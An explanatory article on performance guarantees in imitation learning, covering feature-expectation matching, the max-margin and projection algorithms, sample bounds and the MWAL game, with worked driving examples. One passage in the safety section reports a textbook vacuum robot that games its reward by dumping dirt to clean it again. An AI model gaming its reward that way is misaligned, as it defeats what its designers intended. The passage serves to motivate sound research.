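# Performance guarantees in imitation learning: from feature matching to adversarial and deep methods

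## What does it mean to guarantee that an apprentice does as well as its demonstrator?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from demonstrations. It is useful because people can often show a robot what they want even when they cannot program it, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Most researchers call the demonstrator the "expert", but the theory does not always require expertise, so "demonstrator" is the safer word. The agent that learns is the "apprentice". A performance guarantee is a theorem that, under stated conditions, the apprentice will earn nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The guarantee can hold even for a reward that nobody has written down and that the apprentice never learns.

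*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced the idea with the example of highway driving. A competent driver can list what matters, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front, staying clear of the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. But the driver cannot say how to weigh these against each other. Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could either, and reported that engineers commonly adjust such weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Someone teaching a teenager to drive shows them how by driving, rather than starting with the weights. Abbeel and Ng therefore kept the list, left the weights unknown, and recorded some driving.

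### Values, features and time spent

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. It consists of states (where the cars are), actions (steer towards the left lane), a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state doesn't depend on earlier history. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

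A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of steps that matter, about 10 when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy of high value. Inverse reinforcement learning, as defined in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without a reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the last two with the example of a robot that must cross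 a city quickly after seeing a few routes. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the demonstrator never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead teach it to prefer roads with high speed limits and few stop signs.

A feature is one item on the driver's list, turned into a number between 0 and 1. Write φ(s) for the k features of state s, and suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where nobody knows the weights w*. Abbeel and Ng let the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The value of a policy is then

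E[Σ γ^t R*(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w*·φ(s_t)] = w*·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w*·μ(π).

The third expression is the important step. The weights are the same at every time and in every state, so they come out of the sum and the expectation. This leaves μ(π), a list of k numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the average discounted total of one feature when following the policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are, and an observer can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from recordings without knowing the weights.

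A finer description of behaviour is the occupancy measure, ρ. For each state and action it records how much discounted time the policy spends there:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

The entries of the occupancy measure ρ add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ turns it into a probability distribution. The feature expectations are sums of the features weighted by ρ, μ(π) = Σ ρ(s,a) φ(s), so (1−γ)μ(π) is the average of the features under that distribution. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses the fact that each possible occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy whose rule does not change over time, so matching all of ρ means copying the demonstrator completely. Matching μ is a much weaker requirement because μ retains less information about the policy. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, ρ has 65,536 entries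 and μ has 64.

### The performance gap, with numbers

The performance gap is the demonstrator's value minus the apprentice's, both measured under the true reward. If that reward is linear in the features, with weights w*, the gap equals w*·(μ_E − μ(π)), where μ_E and μ(π) are the feature expectations of the demonstrator and the apprentice.

Take two features, "keeps a safe distance" and "tailgates", and a discount of 0.9. The demonstrator has features (1, 0) at every step. Over an effective horizon of ten steps that gives μ_E = (10, 0). The apprentice averages (0.9, 0.1) at every step, so its feature expectations are (9, 1). If the true weights are (0.5, −0.5), the demonstrator's value is 5 and the apprentice's is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4. The gap is 1. Other weights give other gaps:

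| True weights | Demonstrator's value | Apprentice's value | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −5 | −4 | −1 |

In the last row the true reward favours tailgating, and the apprentice beats its demonstrator by accident. But the gap cannot exceed 1 for any permitted weights. The two lists of feature expectations differ by (1, −1), so the gap is w₁ − w₂, which is at most |w₁| + |w₂|, and that sum is at most 1. This bound is a simple example of a performance guarantee. It covers every reward in the class, and its proof uses only the two lists. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 theorems add an algorithm that finds such an apprentice and a count of the demonstrations it needs.

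The gap also depends on the horizon. With a discount of 0.99 and the same behaviour at each step, the feature expectations become (100, 0) and (90, 10), and the gap under the first set of weights grows from 1 to 10.

### Neither recovering the reward nor copying the actions

An apprentice can achieve a small gap without having learned what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose the car either keeps its distance or tailgates at every moment. Then the demonstrator's driving is optimal under the weights (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1). It is also optimal under (0, 0), which rewards nothing, and Gammelli and colleagues note that this trivial answer fits any demonstrator. More data would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

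The choice among the three non-zero candidates makes no difference for driving on the same road, but it matters once the car can also park, a state with neither feature. Under weights (1, 0), parking gives up ten points, whereas under (0, −1) it is as good as careful driving. A bound on the gap is therefore enough for someone who wants good driving on this road, but not for someone who wants to use the reward in a new setting. Abbeel and Ng stated explicitly that their method may never recover the true reward.

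Copying the demonstrator's actions is a different aim, and high reward doesn't require it. If two routes are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the northern one, an apprentice that always takes the southern one earns the same reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an extreme case in which an apprentice can earn the full reward without seeing any demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations would let it match the distribution of a particular optimal demonstrator.

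However, copying *almost* every action may not be enough. An early slip may take the apprentice into states that the demonstrator never showed it, where it goes on making mistakes. Over T steps the apprentice has T chances to slip, and each slip can spoil all the steps that follow, so an error of ε per step can produce a performance gap of order T²ε. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the term "imitation gap" for the same quantity and recovers this classic bound as a special case. With an error of 1% and a hundred steps, T²ε is 100, which is the most the apprentice could lose if each step is worth at most one point.

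In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) separately analyse the error in the recovered reward, the mismatch between the apprentice's and demonstrator's whole trajectories, and the performance gap under an unknown test reward. If the test reward belongs to the method's reward class, they can bound the performance gap directly, without first showing that the trajectories match.

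### Why a promise about an unknown reward appeals to safety researchers

A hand-written reward can fail to capture what its designer wanted. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Proving that the robot has found the optimal policy doesn't solve this problem, because the proof concerns the written reward, which differs from the intended one. A bound on the performance gap avoids this failure because it holds for every reward in a class, so nobody has to pick the right one.

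Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect the idea to safety work that seeks high-confidence bounds on a policy's performance before deployment, and they extend that work to settings without observed rewards. They compare a policy with the best possible one under the demonstrator's reward rather than with the demonstrator, which is a stricter standard than the performance gap. A later paper in the same line, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), obtained such bounds from visual demonstrations and remarked that safety had received less attention than imitation learning as a whole.

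A guarantee that an apprentice does as well as its demonstrator is much weaker than a guarantee of safety, partly because it is relative to what the demonstrator was trying to do. Abbeel and Ng recorded several driving styles in a simulator, including a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature had a value of 0.1167 in the demonstration and 0.1332 under the apprentice, so the apprentice succeeded by the demonstrator's standard.

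The guarantee also applies only to average performance. The apprentice with feature expectations (9, 1) may tailgate for a tenth of every trip, or drive perfectly on nine trips and tailgate throughout the tenth. Both patterns have the same feature expectations and the same bound. Anyone worried about the second pattern needs a guarantee about bad outcomes as well as the mean, so some researchers have also tried to match the demonstrator's tail risk.

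### What to ask of a guarantee

The guarantee covers only rewards in a chosen class. In the example, the class was every weighted sum of two features with weights of limited size, and the true reward may break either restriction. Suppose it also deducts 0.5 for every step spent too close to a cyclist, and nobody put cyclists on the feature list. An apprentice could then match both listed features exactly and still lose 5 points. Ho and Ermon make the general point that doing well on every reward in a class gives no assurance of imitation if the true reward lies outside it. A broken weight limit can be harder to notice. If the true weight on tailgating is −5, because somebody recorded that feature on too small a scale, the gap in the example rises from 1 to 5.5. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) objects that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee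 holds only if the method's feature scaling matches the true scaling. A class with a separate feature for every state-action pair would contain every reward, but matching all those features amounts to matching the whole occupancy measure. Much of the later work, including GAIL, which replaces the feature list with a neural network, looks for a class of intermediate size.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how accurately μ_E must be estimated from an average over recordings. The error in that average typically halves when the number of recordings quadruples. Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute recording for each driving style, but that was an experiment, not an application of the theorem.

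A theorem about the best policy need not hold for the policy that training produces. Abbeel and Ng assume, for simplicity, a reinforcement learning routine that returns the optimal policy for any reward it receives. This assumption is reasonable on a small grid but substantial with large neural networks.

Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations on one road network does not guarantee a match on another, because feature expectations depend on the transition probabilities. If the task changes, a guarantee can still hold but be of little use. In the driving experiments of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), every demonstration turned left or right, and the new task was to drive straight on. The imitation baseline failed even though it was given the exact policies behind the demonstrations. A bound on the performance gap could still have held,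 because the apprentice did as well as its demonstrators would have done, since they would also have turned.

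## What did Abbeel and Ng prove about matching feature expectations?

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems that bound the number of rounds and recorded demonstrations an algorithm needs to bring an apprentice's feature expectations close to the demonstrator's. Both theorems depend on a short inequality showing that two policies with similar feature expectations have similar values under every allowed reward.

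Abbeel and Ng assume finitely many states and a reward that is a weighted sum of k known features between 0 and 1, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1. The apprentice knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator, so it can compute or estimate the feature expectations of any policy it considers. It also has an idealised reinforcement learning routine, here called the solver, which returns an optimal policy for any weights. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. Abbeel and Ng describe the demonstrator as trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to maximise a reward of this kind, but their proofs don't require this.

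### From similar features to similar values

Write ‖x‖₂ for the length of a vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that the apprentice's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, so that ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ε. Then for any allowed weights w,

|w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| = |w·(μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, with equality when they point the same way. The second holds because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and that sum is at most 1 here.

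In the earlier driving example, the demonstrator had feature expectations (10, 0) and the apprentice (9, 1). The difference, (1, −1), has length √2. The weights (0.5, −0.5) point in the same direction and have length √0.5, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives √0.5 × √2 = 1, exactly the performance gap in the example. The last step replaces √0.5 with 1, which loosens the bound to about 1.41, although no allowed weights produce a gap above 1.

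Each policy's feature expectations are a point in k-dimensional space. This inequality means that a learner can do well on an unknown reward by finding a policy whose point is near the demonstrator's.

### Two ways of getting closer

In this picture a set of weights is a direction, and the solver returns the policy whose point lies furthest in that direction. The max-margin algorithm works as follows:

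1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin: t = max_w min_j w·(μ_E − μ_j).
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise give these weights to the solver as a reward, add the resulting policy to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, in which the algorithm guesses a reward that would explain why the demonstrator behaves differently from the candidates. The calculation is the same one used to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The margin t equals the distance from μ_E to the convex hull of the candidates, the smallest convex region containing all their points.

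Suppose a less careful driver keeps a safe distance on six steps out of ten and tailgates on the other four, so that μ_E = (6, 4), and the algorithm starts with a policy that always tailgates, at (0, 10). Weights that reward keeping a distance and penalise tailgating give the widest margin, about 8.5. For those weights the solver returns the policy that always keeps its distance, at (10, 0). The demonstrator's point now lies on the line between the two policies, so no weights give the demonstrator a higher value than both. The margin is therefore 0 and the algorithm stops.

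Step 2 must make its comparison with all earlier policies. If it used only the latest one, the weights would now reward tailgating, the solver would return the first policy again, and the process would never end. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, where he describes the method as a game between a solver and a classifier meant to recognise the demonstrator.

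Neither policy in the example matches the demonstrator, which is why the algorithm returns a collection of policies. For any allowed weights, at least one of them has a value no more than ε below the demonstrator's, but which one depends on the weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick one with acceptable performance.

To avoid relying on human judgement, the apprentice can use a mixed policy, which picks one of the policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of those policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each one. Choosing the careful policy with probability 0.6 and the tailgating one with probability 0.4 gives (6, 4). In general, solving a quadratic program (a standard type of optimisation problem) gives the point of the convex hull nearest to μ_E and the probabilities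 that produce it.

By Carathéodory's theorem, the mixture never needs more than k+1 policies, however many rounds the algorithm took. In two dimensions, the theorem means that any point inside a polygon also lies inside a triangle formed by three of its corners. A designer therefore has to examine at most k+1 policies.

The mixed policy in the example drives carefully on six trips out of ten and tailgates throughout the other four. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) cite a later theorem showing that any mixed policy can be converted into a single policy that randomises its actions in each state and has the same feature expectations. The conversion requires the occupancy measure of each policy in the mixture.

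Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the projection method, doesn't need a quadratic program in each round. It tracks a single point μ̄ and uses μ_E − μ̄, the vector from that point to the demonstrator's, as the weights. The solver returns a new policy for those weights. The algorithm then moves μ̄ to the point nearest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the new policy's point. Zahavy and colleagues showed that this is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function over a region.

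### Why the algorithms stop

Theorem 1 states that both algorithms reach a margin of at most ε after a number of rounds of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

The proof uses the triangle formed by μ̄, μ_E and the new policy's point, where d is the distance from μ̄ to μ_E. The new policy is optimal for reward weights that point from μ̄ towards μ_E, and the demonstrator's policy was among the solver's options. The new point therefore lies at least as far in that direction as μ_E, so the angle at μ_E is at least 90 degrees.

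In the worst case it is exactly 90 degrees, and the new point lies some distance L to the side of μ_E. The shortest distance from μ_E to the line is then dL/√(L² + d²), which is less than d. L cannot exceed √k/(1−γ), the diagonal of a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1/(1−γ), because all feature expectations lie in that cube. As long as d is at least ε, each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most

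√k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²).

This factor is below 1 and stays the same from round to round. The distance starts at no more than √k/(1−γ), and the theorem counts how many multiplications bring it down to ε. The max-margin algorithm shrinks the distance at least as much in each round, because it uses the nearest point in the whole convex hull. (A lemma in the 2004 paper prints the diagonal as k/(1−γ), but the proof of the theorem uses √k, as do Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*.)

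With two features, a discount of 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is about 1,060 rounds, but the example above needed only one call to the solver. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm from the bound using known results about Frank–Wolfe. They also added "away steps", which reduce the probability of earlier policies that no longer help. With these steps, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², though the rate also depends on the shape of the set of achievable feature expectations.

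The argument about the angle fails if the apprentice cannot achieve the demonstrator's feature expectations. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the agent cannot learn to. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from the agent, so the weights reward it. An agent trained on those weights may get very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. His remedy is for the human to demonstrate again without collecting stars.

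Ambainis and Lim extended the theorem to solvers that fall short of the optimum by less than ε². For an ε of 0.1, the solver must come within 0.01 of the best possible value.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Theorem 1 treats μ_E as known. Theorem 2 covers the realistic case in which the apprentice estimates it by averaging over m independent recordings. With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm stops within the same number of rounds and returns a policy whose value is no more than ε below the demonstrator's, for every allowed reward, if

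m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The proof starts with a single feature, whose discounted total in each recording lies between 0 and 1 after multiplication by 1−γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, the average of these scaled totals is wrong by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). The union bound adds up these probabilities for all k features, so the chance that any of them is wrong by more than τ is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m). Abbeel and Ng set τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). If every feature is that accurate, the estimate of μ_E lies within ε/2 of the truth. They then run the algorithm until the apprentice is within ε/2 of the estimate. The two errors add up to at most ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument the apprentice's performance is within ε of the expert's.

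With 64 features, a discount of 0.99 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 100,000 recordings to guarantee a performance gap of at most 10, where no policy can earn more than 100. This number is partly due to the loose step in the inequality above. The √k in τ converts an error in each feature into a distance, but when the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the error in the value can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a requirement without the factor k for their own algorithm and believed, after correspondence with Abbeel, that the same analysis applied to the projection method. In this example, that would reduce the requirement to about 1,600 recordings.

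There may also be no policy whose feature expectations equal the estimate. In the driving example, every policy's two totals add up to 10, but recordings of finite length give totals that add up to slightly less. The published proof covers only estimates that some mixture of policies can achieve. Abbeel and Ng handled the general case in a longer version, which Ambainis and Lim obtained from them. In the general case, the algorithm converges to a small ball around the estimate in the same number of rounds.

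### The gridworld and the five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on their 128 by 128 grid, where 30% of the agent's actions fail and move it at random. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each region a feature that records whether the agent is in it. Each region had a 10% chance of having a positive reward, and the demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

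When the demonstrator's feature expectations were known exactly, the two algorithms converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng plotted 30 rounds, and by the end the distance, multiplied by 1−γ, was below 0.04. The proof's worst-case bound allows more than 400,000 rounds to reach that distance.

They then varied the number of recordings and compared their method with three ways of copying actions. The first repeated the demonstrator's action in recorded states and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either choosing actions as often as the demonstrator did there or always choosing the most common one. Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few recordings, while the first copying method needed far more. The two methods with one rule per region never came close, because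 a good policy needs different actions within the same region.

This comparison favours inverse reinforcement learning. The features matched the structure of the true reward exactly, and the apprentice had an exact solver that knew the transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored their method by the best policy in its collection, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. The experiment shows how much a correct list of features can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but it doesn't test the effect of a wrong list.

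The second experiment used a simulated highway on which the apprentice's car drove faster than all the others. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style and selected a policy by inspection. The table gives the value of the collision feature for the demonstrator and the apprentice, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

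| Driving style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, apprentice | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

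Abbeel and Ng judged that the apprentice had mimicked the style in every case. It learned the nasty style as readily as the nice one, and only the recording changed between them. Some details matched less closely than others. For example, the nasty apprentice spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, while its demonstrator spent 47%. This experiment had no true reward, so they could not report a performance gap.

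The weights make intuitive sense because they are negative for drivers who avoid collisions, positive for those who seek them, and close to zero for the one who ignores other cars. But the theorems don't guarantee anything about the weights. With the same aim of replacing hand-set trade-offs, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, later inferred the trade-offs between driving costs from a few demonstrations and used them to steer a real robotic car through a parking lot.

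### As well as the demonstrator, and as badly

The central inequality bounds the difference in value in both directions. Syed and Schapire pointed out that an apprentice that matches feature expectations can therefore do neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator. Christiano wrote that the method reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. With true weights (0.5, −0.5), the driver at (6, 4) has value 1, and so does the mixed policy, because it tailgates just as often. The first call to the solver had found a policy that always keeps its distance and has value 5, but the algorithm mixed it with tailgating to match the demonstrator.

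A designer who inspects the collection could choose the careful policy, but would have to know already that tailgating is bad, because the recordings don't show whether it is a bad habit or a preference. Syed and Schapire built this kind of knowledge into their algorithm and obtained a one-sided bound.

### Beyond a fixed list of features

Abbeel and Ng considered linearity a mild restriction if the list of features is rich enough, and it remains a common assumption, as *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) notes. But the number of recordings given by the formula in Theorem 2 grows with the number of features. If each state-action pair of the gridworld had its own feature, the number would rise from 100,000 to about 190 million for the same accuracy.

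Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by calling for methods that learn rewards that are nonlinear in the features, and for ways to construct and select features automatically. Levine, Popović and Koltun later worked on both problems. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) introduced a method for constructing features automatically and compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method on a stretch of simulated highway not used in training. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) addressed nonlinear rewards using Gaussian processes, a flexible statistical model of unknown functions. Abbeel and Ng also suggested constraining the apprentice's occupancy measure directly, though they expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems.

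## How did Syed and Schapire's game change the guarantee?

An apprentice that matches its demonstrator's feature expectations also reproduces the demonstrator's faults. Syed and Schapire changed the apprentice's aim to beating the demonstrator by as much as possible under the least favourable reward. Their theorem bounds the apprentice's value only from below, and the bound can exceed the demonstrator's value if the designer knows which features are good and which are bad.

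Syed and Schapire keep the known transition probabilities and the linear reward R*(s) = w*·φ(s). The weights are still unknown, but they are nonnegative and add up to 1. Features may range from −1 to 1, so the designer records anything undesirable as a negative number. In the driving example, the "tailgates" feature is −1 on each step spent tailgating and 0 otherwise.

### The game and its value

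In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ and an imaginary adversary picks the weights w. The payoff to the apprentice is its lead over the demonstrator under those weights, and the value of the game is

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice's lead is smallest. So v* is the largest lead the apprentice can secure on every feature at once.

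The less careful driver from the previous section tailgates on four steps out of ten, so with the new sign, μ_E = (6, −4). The policy that always keeps its distance has feature expectations (10, 0), which are 4 higher than the driver's on both features, so v* = 4.

Usually no policy is best on every feature. Suppose the features are speed and clearance from other cars, and only two policies are worth considering, a fast one that scores (10, 2) and a cautious one that scores (4, 10). A clumsy demonstrator scores (6, 5). The fast policy is 3 below the demonstrator on clearance, and the cautious one is 2 below on speed, so an adversary could weight the features to make either policy worse than the demonstrator. Choosing between the two policies with equal probability gives an average of (7, 6), which beats the demonstrator by 1 on both features. No other mixture has a larger worst-case lead,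 so v* = 1.

The value of the game is never negative. If the apprentice could randomise its actions in every state, this would be obvious, because it could copy the demonstrator and have a lead of 0. But Syed and Schapire allow only mixtures of deterministic policies, and the demonstrator may randomise. They therefore use von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the value stays the same if the adversary moves first:

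v* = min_w max_ψ [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

Once the adversary has fixed the weights, the apprentice faces an ordinary decision process with a known reward. Every such process has a deterministic optimal policy, whose value is at least the demonstrator's. This holds for any weights, so v* ≥ 0.

### Playing the game one round at a time

A textbook method for solving a game lists every strategy of both players. On the 128 by 128 grid with four actions, the number of deterministic policies has nearly ten thousand digits. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, called MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), avoids the list by storing only one weight for each feature:

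1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ̂_E, by averaging the recordings.
2. Choose a number of rounds T and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)), which is slightly below 1 when T is large.
3. Give every feature a weight of 1.
4. At the start of each round, divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
5. Give the solver the reward w·φ(s) and take the policy it returns.
6. Compute that policy's feature expectations, μ.
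7. Score the policy on each feature i by G(i) = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ̂_E(i)) + 2)/4. This rescales the lead over the demonstrator to lie between 0 and 1.
8. Multiply each weight by β^G(i), so that features on which the policy did well lose weight relative to the others. Then return to step 4.
9. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Almost all the computation is in steps 5 and 6, which the projection method also needs in each round. MWAL doesn't need a quadratic program at the end, because the mixing probabilities are all equal.

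In the example with speed and clearance, T = 100 rounds. The weights start equal, which favours the cautious policy, so the solver returns it. Because this policy scores lower on speed (0.45) than on clearance (0.625), the share of the weight on speed rises a little. After 15 rounds that share passes 4/7, where the fast policy becomes the better choice, and the solver then alternates between the two. The final mixture picks the fast policy with probability 0.43 and beats the demonstrator by 0.58 on speed and 1.56 on clearance. With 10,000 rounds, the smaller margin rises to 0.96, close to the best possible value of 1.

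The proof relies on the weight updates having low regret. The adversary's regret is the difference between its average loss over the T rounds and that of the best single set of weights, chosen in hindsight. On the 0-to-1 scale of the scores, it is at most √(2 ln k/T) + ln k/T. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) derives this bound by tracking the relative entropy (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between any fixed set of weights and the current ones. The relative entropy starts at no more than ln k because the initial weights are equal, and it cannot fall below zero. Rounds in which the current weights do clearly worse than the fixed set reduce it, which limits how much the adversary can lose in total.

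In each round, the solver's policy is the best reply to that round's weights, so its lead under them is at least v*. The average lead over all rounds is therefore at least v* too. Low regret means that no fixed weights, including the true ones, could have made that average much smaller. The mixed policy's lead under any fixed weights equals the average lead under those weights, so it is at least v* minus a small error.

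### The theorem and its error terms

Theorem 2 of Syed and Schapire states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε,

provided that

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where m is the number of recordings and

ε′ ≤ [ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1−γ))] / 3.

The terms in the round brackets allow for imperfect components. ε_P is how far the solver may fall short of the optimum, and ε_F is the error in computing a policy's feature expectations. ε_H is the error from cutting recordings short, and ε_R is the representation error, which is zero if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. With a discount of 0.9, recordings of about 46 steps keep ε_H at 0.1. The remaining error is divided by 3 because ε′ appears in the proof once for the regret and twice for the error in μ̂_E.

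The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in the 2004 theorem. With 100 features, a discount of 0.9, ε = 1 and no error from the imperfect components, the printed formula gives about 18,700 rounds. The 2004 bound is about 424,000 when the apprentice works from recordings. The printed constant looks too small, because the scores in step 7 multiply each lead by (1−γ)/4, but the proof in Syed's thesis divides by 1−γ to convert the regret back. Including the missing 4 multiplies the number of rounds by 16, to about 298,000, but the number still grows with ln k.

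The number of recordings also changes. The table uses the same discount and ε, with a 5% chance of failure and ε′ = 1/3.

| Number of features | Recordings, 2004 theorem | Recordings, 2007 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 12,000 | about 10,800 |
| 100 | about 166,000 | about 14,900 |

With fewer than nine features, the older formula gives a smaller number of recordings. Above that, the number grows much faster than in the newer formula because Abbeel and Ng used Euclidean distance, which requires estimates √k times more accurate and therefore k times as many recordings. Syed and Schapire did not count the saving as an advantage of MWAL because it doesn't depend on the game.

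These counts assume that the apprentice knows the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version that estimates them from the recordings. It uses the estimates only for state-action pairs that the demonstrator visited often, and sends every other transition to an artificial dead state, so the apprentice has no reason to choose actions that the demonstrator rarely took in a given state. The number of recordings needed then grows with the cube of the number of states, reaching tens of trillions for the 128 by 128 grid.

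### What it is worth to know the signs

A positive v* requires some knowledge about the reward beyond the demonstrations. The designer provides it by fixing the sign of each feature so that having more of that feature is never bad, other things being equal. A policy that beats the demonstrator on every feature is then better whatever the weights are.

If the designer isn't sure of the signs, the list can include each feature and its negation. The weights can then favour either direction, and v* falls to 0. For the driver at (6, −4), always keeping a safe distance scores 4 higher than the demonstrator on both original features but 4 lower on both negated ones. To avoid scoring lower on any feature, a policy must match the demonstrator on all of them. Syed proves that if the list contains even one feature and its negation, any policy that achieves v* must match the demonstrator exactly on that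 feature. A designer can therefore have the apprentice copy the demonstrator's choice of lane, for example, and still do better on collisions.

A designer who doesn't know the signs of any of the weights needs only slightly more recordings. The game then requires at most 2k+1 features, including one that is always zero, which lets the weights on the others add up to less than 1. With 100 original features, the number of recordings in the table rises from about 14,900 to about 16,200. However, the designer gives up the chance of doing better than the demonstrator.

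Assuming the wrong sign for a feature's weight can be worse than assuming no sign. Suppose the true reward favours tailgating, perhaps because the demonstrator is a racing driver following closely to reduce drag. The demonstrator then has a value of 4 and the policy that always keeps its distance has a value of 0, although the calculation guaranteed that policy a lead of 4. An apprentice that matched the demonstrator's feature expectations would have had no performance gap.

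Syed notes that a seemingly harmless change of units, such as switching from miles to kilometres per hour, can also alter the best strategy. In the example with speed and clearance, halving the speed values raises the probability of picking the fast policy in the best mixture from 50% to about 55%.

The game can even do without a demonstrator. Setting μ_E to zero turns it into a search for the policy with the highest guaranteed value:

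max_ψ min_w w·μ(ψ).

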